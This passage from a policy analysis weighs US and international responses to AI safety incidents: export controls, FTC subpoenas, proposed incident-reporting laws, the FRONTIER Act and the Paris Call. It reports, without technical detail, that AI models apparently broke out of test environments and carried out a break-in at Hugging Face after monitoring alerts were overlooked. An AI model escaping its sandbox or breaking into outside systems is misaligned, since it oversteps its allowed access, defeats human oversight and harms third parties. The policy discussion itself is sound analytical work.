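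This argument is convincing about the pressure on companies, but the arrangement lacks most of the features that make a licence useful. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, decides on applications and allows appeals. Here, a company can't find out in advance how resistant to jailbreaks its model has to be. Alex Stamos, a security expert who wanted the export restriction lifted, complained of this in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He thought a reasonable discussion about an "undefined standard" for what Fable's filters should block had turned into a national dispute.

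An article in Lawfare similarly objects to improvising. A few weeks' notice may have been enough for software companies to fix flaws with Mythos, but preparing for a biological threat takes far longer, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The article also warns that the administration quickly risked overreaching once it saw the danger. Export controls do have the advantage of speed over the state laws. California can fine a company after the fact, but SB 53 gives it no power to suspend a dangerous model.

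The Federal Trade Commission has meanwhile used its older powers over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

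A subpoena can produce internal records that no incident report would include. But the commission looks mainly at whether a company treated its customers unfairly or misled them, and Hugging Face isn't complaining about a product it bought. Such an inquiry also starts only after officials suspect something.

### Proposals for a federal reporting law

Thallam considers the test incidents preventable and proposes that Congress set up a system for reporting incidents. If they were preventable, companies could learn a lot from each other's mistakes. Anthropic, Meta and Google shared a supplier of test environments, so an early report from one could have led the others to check theirs.

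An older plan that Thallam wrote with three colleagues gives some idea of how this might work. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to create a national hub where companies and whistleblowers could voluntarily report failures, accidents, security breaches and newly discovered dangerous abilities. Voluntary reporting looks too weak after 2026, when Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists found out about them.

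Academic work mostly supports collecting incident reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many AI risks appear only after release, and point to the adverse-event reporting systems long used in medicine and transport. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on the theory that complex systems will eventually have severe accidents, however carefully people check them beforehand. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) favours a legal duty to report, but only for models already released to the public, so that duty would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

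The main objection is that channels for sharing this information already exist. In June Meserole told Congress that strengthening them would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. Many developers voluntarily share information with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, and the Frontier Model Forum's six members have a confidential agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying abilities. Meserole also warned that the most important reports could get lost among many trivial ones.

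Meserole spoke before the test incidents became public, and they weaken his argument. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic searched its records in response to a public statement OpenAI made in July. The companies may also have warned each other privately, but any such warnings came too late to prevent the break-ins. Mackenzie Arnold, who works at the legal research institute LawAI, said at an event that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient", according to the institute's account.

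In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) wants every reporting rule tied to a stated public purpose. Warning other companies requires a quick, short notice, while finding the cause requires a slower, more thorough report. If reporting quickly would interfere with stopping an attack, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details afterwards.

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched, and a company that expects a fine or bad publicity for each discovery might search less. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this risk by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Companies also can't report incidents that nobody notices, so a reporting duty would need to come with a duty to monitor tests.

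The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, goes further than the state laws. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, explains that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, and that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. One of those three is the loss of control of a model. Its author, who isn't a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but wants the definition made explicit.

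On that reading, the bill might have required a report before the Hugging Face break-in. A report on OpenAI's monitoring alert of 27 June would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. But the staff on call let the test continue, so they might not have realised the alert had to be reported.

The bill also has weaknesses:

- It gives the government no power to demand documents or investigate, so officials would know only what the developer chose to tell them. Arnold and Llerena want investigative powers for this reason.
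- It would override the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a court then struck down the federal duties, neither set of rules would apply.
- It has no protection for whistleblowers and provides no money for the new office that would run the system.

The lack of investigators is probably the most serious problem. When OpenAI first described the break-in, it left out the warnings in May and June, and a report to the government could have left them out too. The Canary Institute compares the bill with aviation, where one system collects confidential reports and a separate board investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence. The United States set up a board for cyber incidents in 2022 without giving it subpoena power or a basis in law, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation.

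### The Paris Call

International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no common limits on risk and no deadlines, so a signatory could wait months to send an alert without clearly breaking its promise.

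The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A shared alert system would be most useful if it included the companies that have been slowest to disclose incidents, such as Google.
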